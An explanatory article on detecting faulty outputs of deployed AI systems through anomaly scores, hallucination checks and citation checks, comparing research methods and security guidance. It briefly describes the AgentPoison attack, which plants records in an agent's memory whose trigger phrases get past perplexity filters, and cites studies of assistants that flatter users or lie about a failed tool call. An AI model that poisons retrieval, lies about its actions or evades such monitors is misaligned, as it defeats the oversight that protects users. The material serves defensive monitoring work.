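# Anomaly scoring, hallucination detection and missing citations as ways to flag faulty outputs of deployed AI systems

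## What does it mean for a deployed AI output to fall outside expected bounds?

Output monitoring means checking the text that a language model produces in live use to find the few responses the service should not have given. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, and this does not guarantee that the result is true or even on topic. A busy service produces far more responses than its staff could read, so its operator runs automatic detectors on them and has people review only the flagged ones.

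The signals a detector can use include unusualness, hallucination and missing citations. An anomaly score measures how far a prompt-response pair lies from a baseline, which is a collection of past pairs that represents normal operation. Each pair consists of one input to the model, including any accompanying instructions and documents, and the output. A hallucination is content that is false, or that the model's sources do not support. People use the word for both, which causes confusion. A citation check looks for the source references that a response should contain, on the theory that text without a source may have come from somewhere it should not have.

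### One question about leave

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions about leave. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and the model answers from them. The company's approved collection contains the leave policy, the parental leave policy and a few dozen notices from the personnel department. Software has split these documents into passages and stored each one as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.

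An employee asks how many unused days of leave she can carry into next year. The system converts the question into numbers in the same way, finds the nearest passages, drops any she isn't allowed to read, and puts the rest into the prompt with a standing instruction to answer only from them and to cite them. One passage, section 4 of the leave policy, lets staff carry over five days. The model cites section 4 and correctly says that she must take the days by 31 March, but it wrongly says she can carry over ten.

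The system now writes a log entry with the time, the employee's identity, the full prompt, the response, the model version and the passages it fetched. The record of those passages, called the retrieval log, shows which documents the system fetched, when, and under whose permissions. Then the detectors run (the scores here are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1). The anomaly score is 0.08, because hundreds of past answers look almost exactly like this one. The citation check passes the response because it contains a citation. The last detector is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess another model's output. It compares each claim with the fetched passages and returns 0.91 for lack of support. The company's threshold for that score is 0.80, so the system raises an alert, which it would not have done with a threshold of 0.95. A reviewer then opens the log entry, reads section 4 and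 writes to the employee.

### Four kinds of bound

The reply about ten days was normal in one sense and out of bounds in two others, so "outside expected bounds" needs a separate definition for each sense.

A response crosses the statistical bound when it does not resemble past responses, and the anomaly score measures only this. It crosses the factual bound when it is false, for example when an assistant promises ten days and the company allows five. A live detector seldom has the correct answer available, so hallucination detectors that work without a source have to estimate indirectly whether a response is true, for instance from signs of model uncertainty.

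The evidential bound concerns groundedness, the degree to which the documents given to the model support the claims in its response. The judge in the example measured this. Groundedness and truth usually coincide, but a claim can have either one without the other. If the personnel department forgot to replace last year's policy, the assistant can quote it faithfully and be wrong. If the assistant correctly adds the minimum leave that national law requires, but none of the passages contain that figure, the claim is true but ungrounded.

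Sources define "hallucination" differently. *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, from the monitoring software company Langfuse, defines it as a claim that the available evidence does not support, and calls it "intrinsic" if it also contradicts the source. The consultancy EY treats errors relative to the documents supplied with a query as one kind of hallucination among others. Its list of causes includes knowledge that has gone out of date since training and a retrieval step that failed to deliver the right excerpts. An unsupported claim can therefore be the fault of the search rather than the model, and a reviewer cannot tell which from a detector score.

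The final bound is on access, meaning where the material came from. Suppose an employee asks about leave over Christmas, and the assistant answers from a confidential draft about closing the office, which was in a folder that the permission filter missed. The answer is true, the document supports it, and it reads like any other. It is still unauthorised retrieval, which means fetching a document that the user or system isn't allowed to access, or one from outside the approved collection. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), a handbook for security teams from the software-security non-profit OWASP, describes the same danger. If a company connects an AI system to its records without fine-grained access controls, a harmless-looking question can bring up information that the asker isn't authorised to see.

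None of the three signals measures the access bound directly. A missing citation is at best a hint that the assistant broke it. Langfuse instead uses missing citations, along with numbers that do not occur in the supplied text, as a free first screen for hallucination, and passes only the suspicious cases to a paid judge. To find out whether the assistant used a forbidden document, someone has to compare the retrieval log with the permissions.

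### Unusual answers and wrong answers

Much of the confusion about anomaly scores comes from treating "unusual" as a mild form of "wrong". The leave assistant can produce both correct and wrong answers, and either kind can be usual or unusual.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | "You can carry over five days, as long as you take them by 31 March." | "You can carry over ten days, as long as you take them by 31 March." |
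| **Unusual** | A reservist asks, in Polish, about leave for military training. The assistant answers in Polish from a section nobody had needed before, and gets it right. | An employee asks about sick notes, and the assistant repeats the same half-sentence forty times. |

An anomaly detector flags the outputs in the bottom row. It usefully catches the broken output about sick notes without needing any knowledge of leave policy, but it also sends the reservist's answer to a reviewer even though nothing is wrong with it. The false answer in the top right cell is a more serious problem. A model that has learned to write plausible leave answers will write false ones in the same style. Here the false answer differs from the true one by a single word, so a score based on overall resemblance would barely differ between them.

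On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page that said the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt booked, flew, applied, and got no refund. In the small-claims ruling *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

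OWASP opens its examples of AI incidents with this case and calls the failure a hallucination. But Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the exchange took place nearly three weeks before ChatGPT was released. The chatbot quite possibly used no language model and simply repeated an outdated answer that an employee had typed into a script.

For monitoring, how the answer looked matters more than what caused the error. The answer was polite and on topic, gave a deadline and named a form, so an anomaly detector would very probably have scored it as normal. A citation check would also have passed it, because it linked to the right page. Of the three signals, only hallucination detection that compared the answer with the linked page could have caught the error. The link did not help Air Canada legally either, because the Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no reason why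 customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The error came to light because Moffatt persisted. On 8 February 2023, almost three months after the exchange, an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". OWASP's four-level scale of detection maturity places organisations that learn of incidents through user complaints at the lowest level.

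### Counting hits and false alarms

Judging a detector requires a set of responses that people have already sorted into faulty and acceptable. Suppose the company's reviewers read 1,000 answers from the leave assistant and find 50 faulty ones, and the company then runs a detector over the same answers.

| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
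| **Acceptable** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Papers also call it recall or the true positive rate. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags: 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty, 40 of 135, or about 30%. These numbers describe one detector on one day, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the 80% while the reviewer, who sees only the alerts, finds that seven in ten are a waste of time. (Precision falls further as faults become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.)

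Accuracy is a poor way to judge a detector. The one in the table classifies 895 of 1,000 answers correctly, but a detector that never flags anything would get 950 right.

All these figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the detector catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a random faulty output above a random acceptable one, with ties counting half. For example, if three faulty answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two acceptable ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the faulty answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6). The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would get 0.5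 and a perfect detector would get 1.

AUROC takes in every threshold, including ones so low that the reviewers would get more alerts than they could handle. It also doesn't account for how common faults are. A team that knows only the AUROC cannot work out how many alerts it will get, or how many will point to real faults.

### What the security guidance asks for

OWASP tells security teams to flag inputs and outputs that lie well outside the training distribution, the range of material the model learned from. Its examples are nonsense prompts and odd images. It singles out prompts that combine normal elements in unusual ways, because these often come from attackers probing the system. It also says a spike in anomalies is often evidence of such probing or of data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from).

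This advice is hard to follow literally. The company with the leave assistant most likely rents its model from a provider and has never seen the training data. The training data would be the wrong baseline anyway, because large models learn from recipes and Python code, among much else. A recipe therefore lies well inside the training distribution, though it has no place in an answer about leave. The company can, however, compare new answers with its own past traffic. OWASP suggests something close to this for rented models, which is to compare recent predictions with known-good baselines using statistics such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. But such a statistic describes a whole batch of outputs, so it may show that this week's answers have shifted but cannot identify the one that changed five days to ten. OWASP's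 sample alerts also rely on aggregates, such as a profanity rate above 1%, or a 20% drop in confidence together with a threefold rise in out-of-distribution inputs.

The most concrete list of what to log is in the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS Open. It includes the prompt text, the completion text (the model's response) and the retrieved documents. The Coalition wants the completion text logged partly so that someone can inspect it for hallucinations, and the retrieved documents partly to detect unauthorised access. OWASP likewise asks for full request and response logs in RAG systems, with details of what the system retrieved. Without these fields, none of the detectors in the leave example would have any data to check. The Coalition's list also includes the person's identity, but not the permissions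 they held at the time. Permissions can change when people change jobs or folders change owners, so a reviewer in March may be unable to tell whether an employee had the right to read a document that the system retrieved in January.

The Coalition for Secure AI says less about what to do with the records. It advises clear thresholds and "baseline calibration" to avoid false positives, but doesn't explain how to set them. It recommends that organisations write response plans for hallucinated critical data and unauthorised RAG retrieval, but its six sample plans deal with poisoned data, injected instructions and stolen cloud credentials. One of them, for screening training data, sets an anomaly threshold of 0.85 without giving a reason.

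Neither organisation supports its detection advice with a measured detection rate or false alarm rate. The percentages in the Coalition's case studies measure the success of attacks. One case study covers AgentPoison, an attack that researchers built to plant malicious records in the memory or document store of an AI agent. Agents retrieved those records in at least 82% of cases, and the attack succeeded from end to end in at least 63%. According to the same case study, the phrases that trigger the attack read as coherent text and get past perplexity filters, which use a language model to score how unlikely a text is. Perplexity filters are simple anomaly detectors, so this failure is the closest thing to a performance result in the two guides. It may not apply to ordinary faults, however, because the researchers tuned the trigger phrases to read naturally.

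## How is a prompt and its response scored for being unusual?

Anomaly scoring, which researchers usually call out-of-distribution detection, converts text into numbers and compares them with a baseline. These methods score one prompt-response pair at a time, so finding a shift across all traffic requires other statistics. The simplest methods use the probabilities that a language model gives to words, and most others measure distances between embeddings.

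### Likelihood and perplexity

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Anyone with access to those probabilities can go back over a finished response and look up how probable each of its tokens was. For a prompt *x* and a response *y* of *T* tokens, the average negative log-probability is

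$$\ell(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each token adds a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is zero for a probability of 1, about 0.11 for 0.9, and about 3.0 for 0.05. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average penalty, so it ranks responses in the same order as that average. A high value means the model gave the response's tokens low probabilities on average.

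Suppose the leave assistant's correct answer about carrying over five days has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9. Its average is 0.11. Now put "ten" in place of "five" and give that one token a probability of 0.05. The average rises to 0.25. A correct answer in Polish, with every token at 0.6, gets 0.51. By this measure the correct Polish answer is about twice as odd as the false English one, because the average spreads one improbable word over nineteen ordinary ones. Even the 0.05 is generous, since the assistant wrote "ten" itself and the model probably gave the word a fair chance when it did. (Hallucination detectors use token probabilities too, but in other ways.)

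The score can miss fluent text on the wrong subject. Suppose an employee asks the leave assistant for a lasagne recipe and gets one. The formula measures how probable the response is given the prompt, and the words "pasta sheets" are highly probable after a request for lasagne. The average doesn't reflect that the company never wanted its leave assistant to give out recipes, so a good recipe scores as normal.

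One fix is to score the prompt as well, using a model trained specifically on normal traffic. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whole safe conversations, including the user's messages, and used the average penalty per token as the anomaly score. Such a model would assign a low probability to the request for lasagne. But the averaging problem remains. The score worked well on extremely flattering replies, where odd wording runs through the whole text, but poorly when an assistant lied about a failed software call, because the lie took up only a few tokens of a long conversation.

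Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare the probabilities from two models, a general one and a copy trained further on normal text. The further training should make an answer about leave much more probable but not a recipe, so the comparison identifies the recipe as unusual, however fluent it is. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, object that running two models takes too much computation, and that the method assumes the general model already covers every kind of anomaly.

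### Distance in embedding space

The leave system already turns passages into embeddings. It can also embed its past answers, so that each becomes a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A new answer is unusual if its point is far from theirs.

The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from the new point to the closest old point. Some versions use the *k*-th closest instead, so that a single stray answer in the baseline doesn't make everything near it look normal. The company must keep all the old points and search them for each new one.

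Mahalanobis distance replaces the old points with a summary. The summary consists of their mean, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how widely the points spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. The squared distance of a new point *z* is

$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

Dividing by the covariance makes a step count for less in a direction where normal answers vary a lot. Take embeddings of only two numbers, with mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 1), which means a variance of 4 along the first axis, 1 along the second, and no link between them. The points (2, 2) and (2.83, 0) both lie 2.83 from the mean by an ordinary ruler. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

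$$\frac{2^2}{4} + \frac{2^2}{1} = 5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2.83^2}{4} + \frac{0^2}{1} = 2$$

With a threshold of 4, only (2, 2) would raise an alert. It has moved two units in a direction where normal answers seldom move more than one.

The correction can improve detection considerably. In a test by Ganguly and colleagues on 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones, the AUROC was 0.733 with ordinary distance from the mean and 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance.

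Distance from the mean assumes that normal text forms a single cluster, and it can miss strange answers when there are several. Suppose half the old answers concern sick leave, half concern parental leave, and the two groups are far apart. The mean then falls in the empty space between them, and a strange answer at the mean gets a distance of zero. Nearest-neighbour distance would flag it. *Rainproof* (2022) plots the internal features of translation models, shows several clusters of this kind, and marks the mean of the fitted distribution among them.

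### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Much of the later work starts from *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022). They studied models that summarise or translate, which are narrower than chatbots but easier to test because the normal material is known exactly. Their summariser was trained on BBC news articles. They averaged the model's internal vectors over the article's tokens to get an input embedding, and over the summary's tokens to get an output embedding. They then fitted one mean and covariance to the input embeddings and another to the output embeddings.

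Some texts lie far from any mean, for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. Ren and colleagues therefore subtracted a second distance, measured from a background of general web text:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = D^2(z;\, \mu, \Sigma) - D^2(z;\, \mu_0, \Sigma_0)$$

Here μ₀ and Σ₀ describe the background. A negative score means the text is closer to BBC news than to general web text, and a positive score marks it as unusual. For the summaries, the background was the summariser's output on ordinary web pages. The calculation reuses numbers the model already produces, so it adds almost no computation.

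The summariser then received articles from news publishers other than the BBC, personal stories from Reddit and chat transcripts. The AUROC measures how well each score separated these from BBC material.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 publications) | Reddit stories | Chat transcripts (SAMSum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, article | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
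| Mahalanobis, summary | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, article | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, summary | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The 0.424 is worse than chance because the summariser tended to give its summaries of unfamiliar CNN and Daily Mail articles a higher probability than its summaries of BBC ones. A common failure on CNN articles was the short, fluent but useless summary "All images are copyrighted".

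Perplexity was of some use for judging quality on familiar material, but less so on unfamiliar material. Ren and colleagues had crowd workers rate summaries from 1 to 5 and measured how well each score's ranking matched the workers', on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Perplexity reached 0.256 on BBC articles but only 0.068 on the less familiar chat transcripts. Combining perplexity with the distance scores raised the agreement over all the material from 0.300 to 0.422.

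In the translation tests, no score was effective at identifying legal texts as unusual (AUROCs ranged from 0.355 to 0.511), possibly because these texts shared more single words with the training material than any other test set did. This failure did little harm because the system translated legal texts better than most of the other unfamiliar material.

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated the summarisation test with the same kind of model. Perplexity again did worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles, at 0.417. But plain Mahalanobis distance on the summaries got only 0.627 there, far below the 0.944 in the table. The two teams may have fitted their baselines differently (Ren and colleagues used reference summaries written by people), and the gap suggests that such details matter a lot. Averaged over four test sets, nearest-neighbour distance beat Mahalanobis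 distance on the summaries, 0.885 to 0.860, but lost on the articles, 0.804 to 0.884.

Hofmann and colleagues blame the averaging of token vectors. In their two-token example, a normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while an unusual text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both average out to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can separate them. Their method, AP-OOD, instead takes several weighted averages, using learned weights that can put most of the weight on a few informative tokens. With the threshold set to pass 95% of normal articles, AP-OOD missed 4.67% of the unusual ones, and plain Mahalanobis distance missed 39.69%. On translation, though, AP-OOD still missed 70.37%.

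Distinguishing BBC text from Reddit text is also easier than distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. When Ganguly and colleagues applied relative Mahalanobis distance to embeddings of toxic and hateful text, its AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.65 on all six test sets. On six sets of harmful or adversarial prompts, its AUROC was below 0.5.

### PROOD

A prompt can be hard to judge without its response. "How can I kill a child" might be a threat or a question about stopping a child process (a program started by another program), and the response usually makes clear which. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) uses this example to argue for scoring the prompt and response together.

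PROOD starts from a label in plain words, such as "impossible to answer" or "harmful or illegal". The language model LLaMA 3 writes 200 prompts that fit the label and 200 that don't. To keep the prompts varied, each has to include a word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 common words. LLaMA 3 also answers all 400 prompts. PROOD then computes an embedding *P* of each prompt and an embedding *R* of each response, and joins each prompt's *P* with its response's *R* into one list of numbers, *Z*.

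Next it fits a Gaussian, the multidimensional version of the bell curve, to the 200 pairs that fit the label and another to the 200 that don't. A full covariance matrix for *Z* would have more than 8 million entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred examples. (Tint tried it, and it scored zero on every test.) PROOD keeps only the variance of each number and the covariance between matching positions in *P* and *R*. For a new pair, the score is

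$$\Lambda(Z) = \log \frac{p_{\text{fits}}(Z)}{p_{\text{doesn't fit}}(Z)}$$

A high score means the pair looks more like the examples that fit the label. PROOD can update the score after each token of the response and stop the model early. In the tests, it had 20 tokens to reach a probability above 0.99 or below 0.01, and if it reached neither, it accepted the pair.

Tint tested PROOD on three collections:

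- TrustLLM has 560 questions that a model can't answer without outside tools, such as questions about the current weather. Tint mixed in 300 ordinary instructions.
- OR-Bench has toxic prompts and harmless prompts that merely sound toxic. Tint drew 100 of each from ten categories.
- AdvBench has 520 requests for illegal or unethical help, disguised with junk text. Tint again added ordinary instructions.

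The baselines were four language models that judged the prompts directly, a simple comparison of embeddings by cosine distance (based on the angle between them), and COOD, an earlier detector that looks only at the prompt. Tint reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. For scale, the leave detector that caught 40 of 50 faulty answers and raised 95 false alarms has an F1 of 0.43.

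| Method | TrustLLM | OR-Bench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.805 | 0.911 | 0.784 |
| Cosine distance | 0.692 | 0.744 | 0.731 |
| COOD, prompt only | 0.943 | 0.891 | 0.871 |
| COOD's scoring rule inside PROOD | 0.958 | 0.912 | 0.922 |
| PROOD | 0.987 | 0.927 | 0.934 |

Tint did not run PROOD on prompts alone, so the table doesn't isolate what the response adds. The two COOD rows offer the closest to a fair comparison. They use the same scoring rule, but the version inside PROOD appears to use the responses as well. That version scores 1.5 points higher on TrustLLM, 2.1 on OR-Bench and 5.1 on AdvBench. One would expect the response to help most on AdvBench, where the junk text garbles the prompt but not the reply.

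Some of the baseline figures can't be right. For COOD on AdvBench, Tint reports a false alarm rate of 7.8% at a detection rate of 95%, and an AUROC of 0.821. But with those two rates, the AUROC must be at least 0.95 × 0.922, or 0.876. The cosine figures for TrustLLM and AdvBench are inconsistent in the same way. The error may be in only one column, but it makes the reported margins over these baselines less trustworthy.

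A bigger limitation for output monitoring is that the labels in all three collections describe the prompt. If someone asks about the weather and the model replies that it has no live data, PROOD is supposed to flag the pair even though the reply is good. The tests therefore measure how well a response helps to expose a bad prompt, but not how well PROOD finds a bad response to a good prompt, which is what the company with the leave assistant mostly needs.

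### Dynamic mode decomposition

PROOD reduces each text to a single embedding. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson, 2026) keeps one embedding per token, so that a text becomes a path through the embedding space. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), a technique that engineers use to study fluid flow, finds a matrix that predicts each point on the path from the one before.

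The procedure needs prompts and responses that already carry a label, safe or unsafe. It reduces each token's embedding to the 500 directions in which the data vary most, and adds products and powers of some of the strongest ones so that the matrix can capture curved patterns. It then fits four matrices by least squares: for safe prompts, unsafe prompts, safe responses and unsafe responses. To classify a new pair, it runs the prompt and the response through their two matrices each and adds up the squared prediction errors, *E*:

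$$\Delta = \sqrt{E_{\text{unsafe}}^{\text{response}} + E_{\text{unsafe}}^{\text{prompt}}} - \sqrt{E_{\text{safe}}^{\text{response}} + E_{\text{safe}}^{\text{prompt}}}$$

If the "unsafe" matrices predict the text better, Δ is negative. The classifier flags the pair when Δ falls below a threshold.

Akrout and colleagues tested this with three embedding models on 12,000 samples from Aegis 2.0, 12,000 from BeaverTails and 710 from a synthetic set in which a model reasons about a request before refusing it. Aegis and BeaverTails contain human prompts with answers from small language models. The team quoted published scores for rival detectors rather than running them, including an F1 of up to 87.3% for a moderation model on BeaverTails. For the rival on Aegis, they give 80.8% in one place and 86.8% in another. Their own best result on Aegis was 77.0%.

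Only on BeaverTails did they also score the prompts alone, which makes it the clearest evidence on what the response contributes. These are the F1 scores for texts of all lengths:

| Input | Qwen3-Embed | Mistral | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 73.1% | 68.5% | 66.6% |
| Response only | 80.0% | 77.2% | 77.7% |
| Both | 80.0% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

Scoring the prompt and response together gains 7 to 12 points over scoring the prompt alone, but at most one point over scoring the response alone. The prompt-only scores are weaker than they look. The published recall and accuracy figures imply that somewhat more than half of the test pairs are unsafe, so a detector that flagged everything would get an F1 of a little over 70%. The paper's highest score, 86.7% for texts of at least 150 tokens, is also less impressive given that about two thirds of those texts are unsafe and flagging them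 all would get about 80%.

Akrout and colleagues report "consistent improvements" from including the prompt. But on Aegis at all lengths, including the prompt raised F1 by 1.7 points with Llama-3, left it unchanged with Mistral and lowered it by 1.0 with Qwen3-Embed.

The motivating example is a shop's chatbot that wrongly approves a $250 refund when a customer asks about a missing parcel. The prompt and the response each look harmless, and the fault lies in the combination. It's hard to see how the formula would catch this. If the "safe" matrices predict both the prompt and the response better, they also predict the sum better, so Δ is positive and the pair looks harmless, at least with the threshold at zero. The formula could catch the fault only if the embedding model processed both texts together, so that the response's embeddings already carried some trace of the prompt. PROOD at least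 has terms that link the prompt to the response.

### Learning from normal pairs or from bad ones

A one-class detector learns only from normal examples and flags whatever differs from them, whereas a supervised classifier trains on both normal and abnormal examples to tell them apart.

| Method | What it learns from | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores | Normal text | One-class |
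| Relative Mahalanobis | Normal text and unlabelled web text | One-class, with a background |
| Trust The Typical | About 40,000 safe prompts | One-class |
| AP-OOD | Normal text, plus outliers if available | Either |
| PROOD | 200 synthetic pairs that fit a label and 200 that don't | Supervised |
| DMD classifier | Labelled safe and unsafe pairs | Supervised |

PROOD and the method from Akrout and colleagues both fit a model to examples of what they are meant to catch, although Tint calls PROOD "zero-shot" and Akrout and colleagues say theirs needs no task-specific training. Examples for this kind of supervision are hard to find. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) points out that real outliers are too varied for anyone to collect a full set. A company that has just launched a leave assistant, for example, has plenty of normal answers but hardly any faulty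 ones.

Ganguly and colleagues make the strongest claims for the one-class approach. Their detector turns a prompt into three embeddings, describes each by its position relative to its nearest safe neighbours, and learns the normal range of those descriptions. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive language, it caught 95% of the offensive texts with a false alarm rate of 2.0%, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a supervised safety model.

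But the safe texts in this test were instructions to an assistant, while the offensive ones came from another collection, so a detector could do well by recognising the source. On BeaverTails, whose unsafe prompts are also requests to an assistant, the two versions of the method had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.61, compared with 0.85 for DuoGuard. The method's steady results in more than 14 languages raise the same doubt. If the safe texts were all in English, a detector that flagged every non-English prompt would have scored just as well.

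In a more careful comparison, Feng and colleagues trained a guard model, a supervised safety classifier like those some live services use, on 85,164 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), insecure code and extreme flattery. They set every detector to a false alarm rate of 1% on familiar safe conversations. The guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kind it had trained on, and on average 38.8% of the unfamiliar kinds.

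Adding a perplexity score raised that 38.8% to 43.1%, adding Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 44.8%, and adding both raised it to 45.7%. Feng and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis baseline to safe conversations only, but the score used the guard model's internal vectors, so it depended indirectly on the bad examples that model was trained on. The gain is modest, and some kinds of failure were missed almost entirely. The guard model alone caught none of the insecure code, and the best combination caught 1.8%. Still, adding an anomaly score to a small guard model worked at least as well as using a guard model twenty times the size, and it takes less compute.

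### Three answers from the leave assistant

A one-class detector would very likely flag the reservist's correct answer in Polish about military training. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili and ran their detectors on them. The guard model alone flagged none, but with Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the baseline reduced that rate to 7.6% and left the detection of real failures unchanged.

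That result is encouraging for a company with a reviewer who can mark answers as harmless, but this particular company may take years to receive twenty questions in Polish. It could machine-translate some old answers instead, as Feng and colleagues did. An embedding model that places translations close together might also help with the language, but not with the unfamiliar subject.

The false answer about ten days gets past all or nearly all of these methods, because changing one word barely changes their scores. Supervision wouldn't help much. The company could give PROOD the label "states the wrong number of days", but whether ten is wrong depends on section 4 of the leave policy, and next year's policy may make it right. Even if the prompt includes that section, PROOD turns the whole prompt into one embedding, which a single number barely affects. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to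 Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats wrong answers as a kind of outlier, but its detector needs the internal representations of the model that wrote them, which a company that rents its model usually can't access.

Embedding distance should easily pick out an answer on a forbidden subject far from leave, such as the lasagne recipe, but it may miss one on a closer subject. Suppose the company has told the assistant not to give legal advice, and an employee whose leave request was refused asks whether she can take the matter to a tribunal. The assistant tells her that she has a strong case. Its answer is full of words that are common in the other answers, such as "annual leave", "notice" and "employer", so its embedding may well fall among the normal ones, much as the legal texts did for Ren and colleagues.

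A supervised detector has the advantage here because the company can say in advance what it doesn't want. The company could give PROOD the label "gives legal advice" and have 400 examples within the hour. It would also have good reason to score the response, because a detector that read only the prompt couldn't distinguish this answer from an acceptable one, such as telling the same employee to speak to the personnel department.

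## Can a hallucination be detected when there is no source to check against?

If an employee asks the leave assistant how many days of paid leave the law guarantees her, and none of the company's documents contain the figure, the model answers from what it learned in training. A hallucination here means a false statement, and a detector has to look for signs that the model is uncertain. Anyone who can send the model a question can ask it again and see whether the answer changes. Token probabilities also provide evidence if the provider returns them. The model's internal activations do too, but only someone who runs the model can use them.

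### Asking again

Asking a model the same question many times can help detect hallucinations without a source. Facts that recur across the answers are probably facts the model learned, and those that keep changing are probably invented. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains why with an example. After the words "Lionel Messi is a", a language model gives most of the probability to "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions. The model still picks one, but it may pick a different one next time.

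SelfCheckGPT samples 20 more answers to the same question and compares each sentence of the original response with each new answer. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, must be above zero, or the extra answers would nearly all be the same. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing, and the best was to ask a language model whether each new answer supports the sentence. If 18 of the 20 don't support it, the sentence scores 0.9.

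For the test, GPT-3 wrote Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people. Annotators judged all 1,908 sentences and found 73% at least partly false. Manakul and colleagues report the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. Random guessing would score 73.0 on this measure, because its score equals the percentage of sentences that are false.

| Method | False sentences | Accurate sentences |
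|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities, averaged | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, counting rare words | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, with a classifier that detects contradictions | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, with a language model as judge | 93.4 | 67.1 |

They also replaced the 20 extra answers with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The score for detecting false sentences barely changed, from 93.4 to 93.6. But on the harder task of finding badly false sentences in passages that weren't entirely false, the real paragraph raised the score from 53.2 to 65.3. A source evidently helps most when a text mixes true and made-up claims, as most wrong answers from a deployed system do.

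The passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one with the judge version takes 20 new answers and about 160 calls to the judge. Most of this computation seems avoidable, since cutting the number of new answers from 20 to four lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 78.3 to 76.5.

### Semantic entropy

"Paris" and "It's Paris" give the same answer in different words and with different token probabilities, so a detector that measures variation in wording will find uncertainty where there is none. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure variation in meaning instead. They aim to detect only confabulations, which are hallucinated claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when they asked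 a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the right mutation of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Group them by meaning. A language model or a smaller classifier checks whether answer A implies answer B and whether B implies A, and if both hold, the two go into the same cluster.
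3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and compute the entropy over the clusters.

For a question *x* and clusters *C*₁ to *C*ₖ, that gives

$$p(C_i \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C_i} p(s \mid x), \qquad H(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p(C_i \mid x)\,\log p(C_i \mid x)$$

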